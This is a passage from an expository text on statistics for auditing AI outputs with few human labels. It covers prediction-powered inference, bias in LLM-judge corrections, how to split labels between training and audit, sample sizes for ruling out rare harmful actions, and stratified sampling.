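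A poor scorer can even make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying the scores by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms. A weight of 0 ignores the scorer, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. This differs from shrinkage, which accepts some bias in return for a lower variance. With the best weight, each label is worth

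$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

ordinary labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth 1.3, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth 5.3.

### How well this works with AI predictions and judges

The gains in practice can be small. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), language models predicted people's answers to three survey questions. Depending on the method, the models' average answers were off by 35% to 86%. Correcting them with 100 human answers reduced the error to between 3% and 5%, but those 100 answers were worth only as much as 101 to 114 human answers used without the models. The best weights on the models' predictions averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so most of the information came from the 100 people. With the weight fixed at 1, the 100 answers were worth only 57 to 68.

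Correcting the overall average can also make the estimate for a particular group worse. On the question about diet, the same correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Similarly, an audit that pools algebra and geometry could get the overall average right even if its estimates for both subjects are wrong.

Evaluation with AI judges has the same statistical structure, with a few human verdicts and many automatic ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of such uses and extends the method to rankings in which earlier verdicts determine which models people compare next.

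Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can go wrong when a team saves labels by reusing an old correction. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that a judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If $p$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, the corrected accuracy is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of model A's correct answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. If A is 75% accurate, the judge accepts 86% of its answers, and the formula recovers the 75%. Now suppose model B is also 75% accurate but writes more convincing wrong answers, so the judge rejects only 30% of them. The judge accepts 89% of B's answers, and using A's rates in the formula gives an estimate of 82%. The correction widens the gap between two equally accurate models from 2.5 points to 7.

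The borrowed correction is a population-level prior because it assumes the judge's error rates on one model's answers apply to another's. The correction divides by the judge's quality, which magnifies any mistake in that assumption. On biology questions, Fiedler found that one judge had a quality of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's, where zero means the verdicts carry no information. On those questions, a borrowed correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Methods based on labels for each model's own answers performed much better in simulations.

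### Dividing labels between training and the audit

More training labels may give a better scorer, but they leave fewer for measuring the gap. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, derive a simple rule for when training is worthwhile. If $s$ of $n$ labels go to training, the final estimate is more precise than a plain average of all $n$ labels only if

$$R^2(s)>\frac{s}{n}$$

where $R^2(s)$ is the share of the labels' variance that the trained scorer explains. Spending 100 of 400 labels on training therefore pays only if the scorer explains more than 25%.

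Spending labels on training is harder to justify if a usable scorer already exists. The scorer described above as worth 2.1 labels explains 52% of the variance. Further training on 100 of the 400 labels would have to raise this to more than 64% just to make up for the smaller audit.

In a test on expert wine ratings, the best share for training was about 10% of 10,000 labels. The fitted formula would give about 15% for a budget of 400, if it holds for so few labels. Krsteski and colleagues tried several splits of 1,000 human answers and got the smallest error with 20% for training. Both results favour giving most labels to the audit, but only if the aim is an accurate average. A team that wants a better scorer for best-of-N should give more to training and keep just enough to check the result.

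### Rare errors

An audit of 400 steps can estimate a common error rate quite well, but it says much less about rare failures. If a share $p$ of actions is harmful, the chance of finding none in $n$ random checks is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, this chance must be at most 5% when $p=0.01$, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 299$$

A team therefore needs about 300 labels with no errors. If it finds one error, it needs about 470 labels in total. For a limit of one error in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 labels with no errors, which would take 1,000 hours at *Counsel*'s 20 minutes per trace. The labels should also come from different traces, because errors in one trace tend to occur together.

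The scorer offers little help here and can create false confidence. Suppose it gives every action a 0.999 chance of being acceptable, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. A sample of 400 will contain no harmful actions 67% of the time. In those samples, every gap between label and score is +0.001, so the gaps have no variance and the usual formula gives an acceptable rate of 100% with no uncertainty. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on large samples, which avoid this mistake but are wider.

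A detector can reduce the number of actions experts must check, but most of its alarms will be false. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful actions and raises false alarms on 1% of acceptable ones. Among 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. The detector is still very useful for finding harmful actions, because experts would check about 12 alarms to find each one, compared with about 1,000 actions chosen at random. But automatically blocking every flagged action would stop about 11 acceptable actions for each harmful one.

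Experts' mistakes matter more when harmful actions are rare. An expert who wrongly condemns 1% of acceptable actions will report about ten harmful ones in a sample of 1,000 even if there are none. A second expert's review of each reported case would remove many of these false reports, unless both experts share a misunderstanding. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) stresses that annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. None of the statistical corrections above can detect this, because they all treat the expert label as the truth.

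### Choosing which steps to check

A team can sample some kinds of step more heavily and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as it weights the results. In *stratified sampling*, it divides the steps into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by the group's size. The classical rule, due to Jerzy Neyman, allocates labels in proportion to

$$W_h\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

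where $W_h$ is the share of all steps in group $h$, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the labels in it, and $c_h$ is the cost of one label.

Suppose a scorer is confident about 90% of the steps, of which 2% are wrong, and doubtful about the other 10%, of which 40% are wrong. If every label costs the same, the best split for estimating the overall error rate is 72% of the labels to the confident group and 28% to the doubtful one. With this split, 400 labels give as precise an estimate as about 710 drawn at random. Active labelling would put all 400 in the doubtful group. That may be best for training, but it would miss the mistakes in the confident group, which are almost a third of the wrong steps in this example.

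Wu and colleagues' check of a public dataset shows why experts need to label both the solutions a verifier flags and those it passes. Their verifier flagged 53,700 of 674,000 solutions, and experts confirmed errors in 44 of 50 flagged solutions chosen at random. From this they estimate that more than 7.0% of the dataset contains errors. The total could be higher because the experts didn't check any of the 620,000 solutions that passed. If 3% of those were also faulty, it would be 9.8%.

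Neyman's rule requires the standard deviations, which nobody knows in advance. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that estimates them as the labels come in. It gives each new label to the group with the largest estimated reduction in error, using an optimistic estimate. Otherwise, a group whose first few labels all agreed would appear to need no more. In simulations the method matched the error of an even division with up to 22.7% fewer labels, but on a real survey with 68 questions it saved at most 4.5%.

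Labels from past cases can also guide the allocation. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses old surveys to predict which new questions will need the most human answers, then makes the final correction using only the new answers. This is an unusually safe use of a population-level prior, because a wrong prior wastes some labels but doesn't bias the estimate.

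The same weighting lets a team seek out unusual steps, where a scorer that favours typical reasoning is most likely to be wrong. If 1,000 of 100,000 steps use an uncommon method, a random sample of 400 will include about four of them. The team could instead label 100 uncommon steps and 300 ordinary ones, so that each uncommon step stands for 10 steps and each ordinary one for 330. Experts might then find that 60 of the 100 uncommon steps are correct and that the scorer rejected half of those. Four steps would be too few to show this reliably. The team still needs the 300 ordinary steps, because the uncommon group contains only the kinds of unusual step that someone thought to look for.
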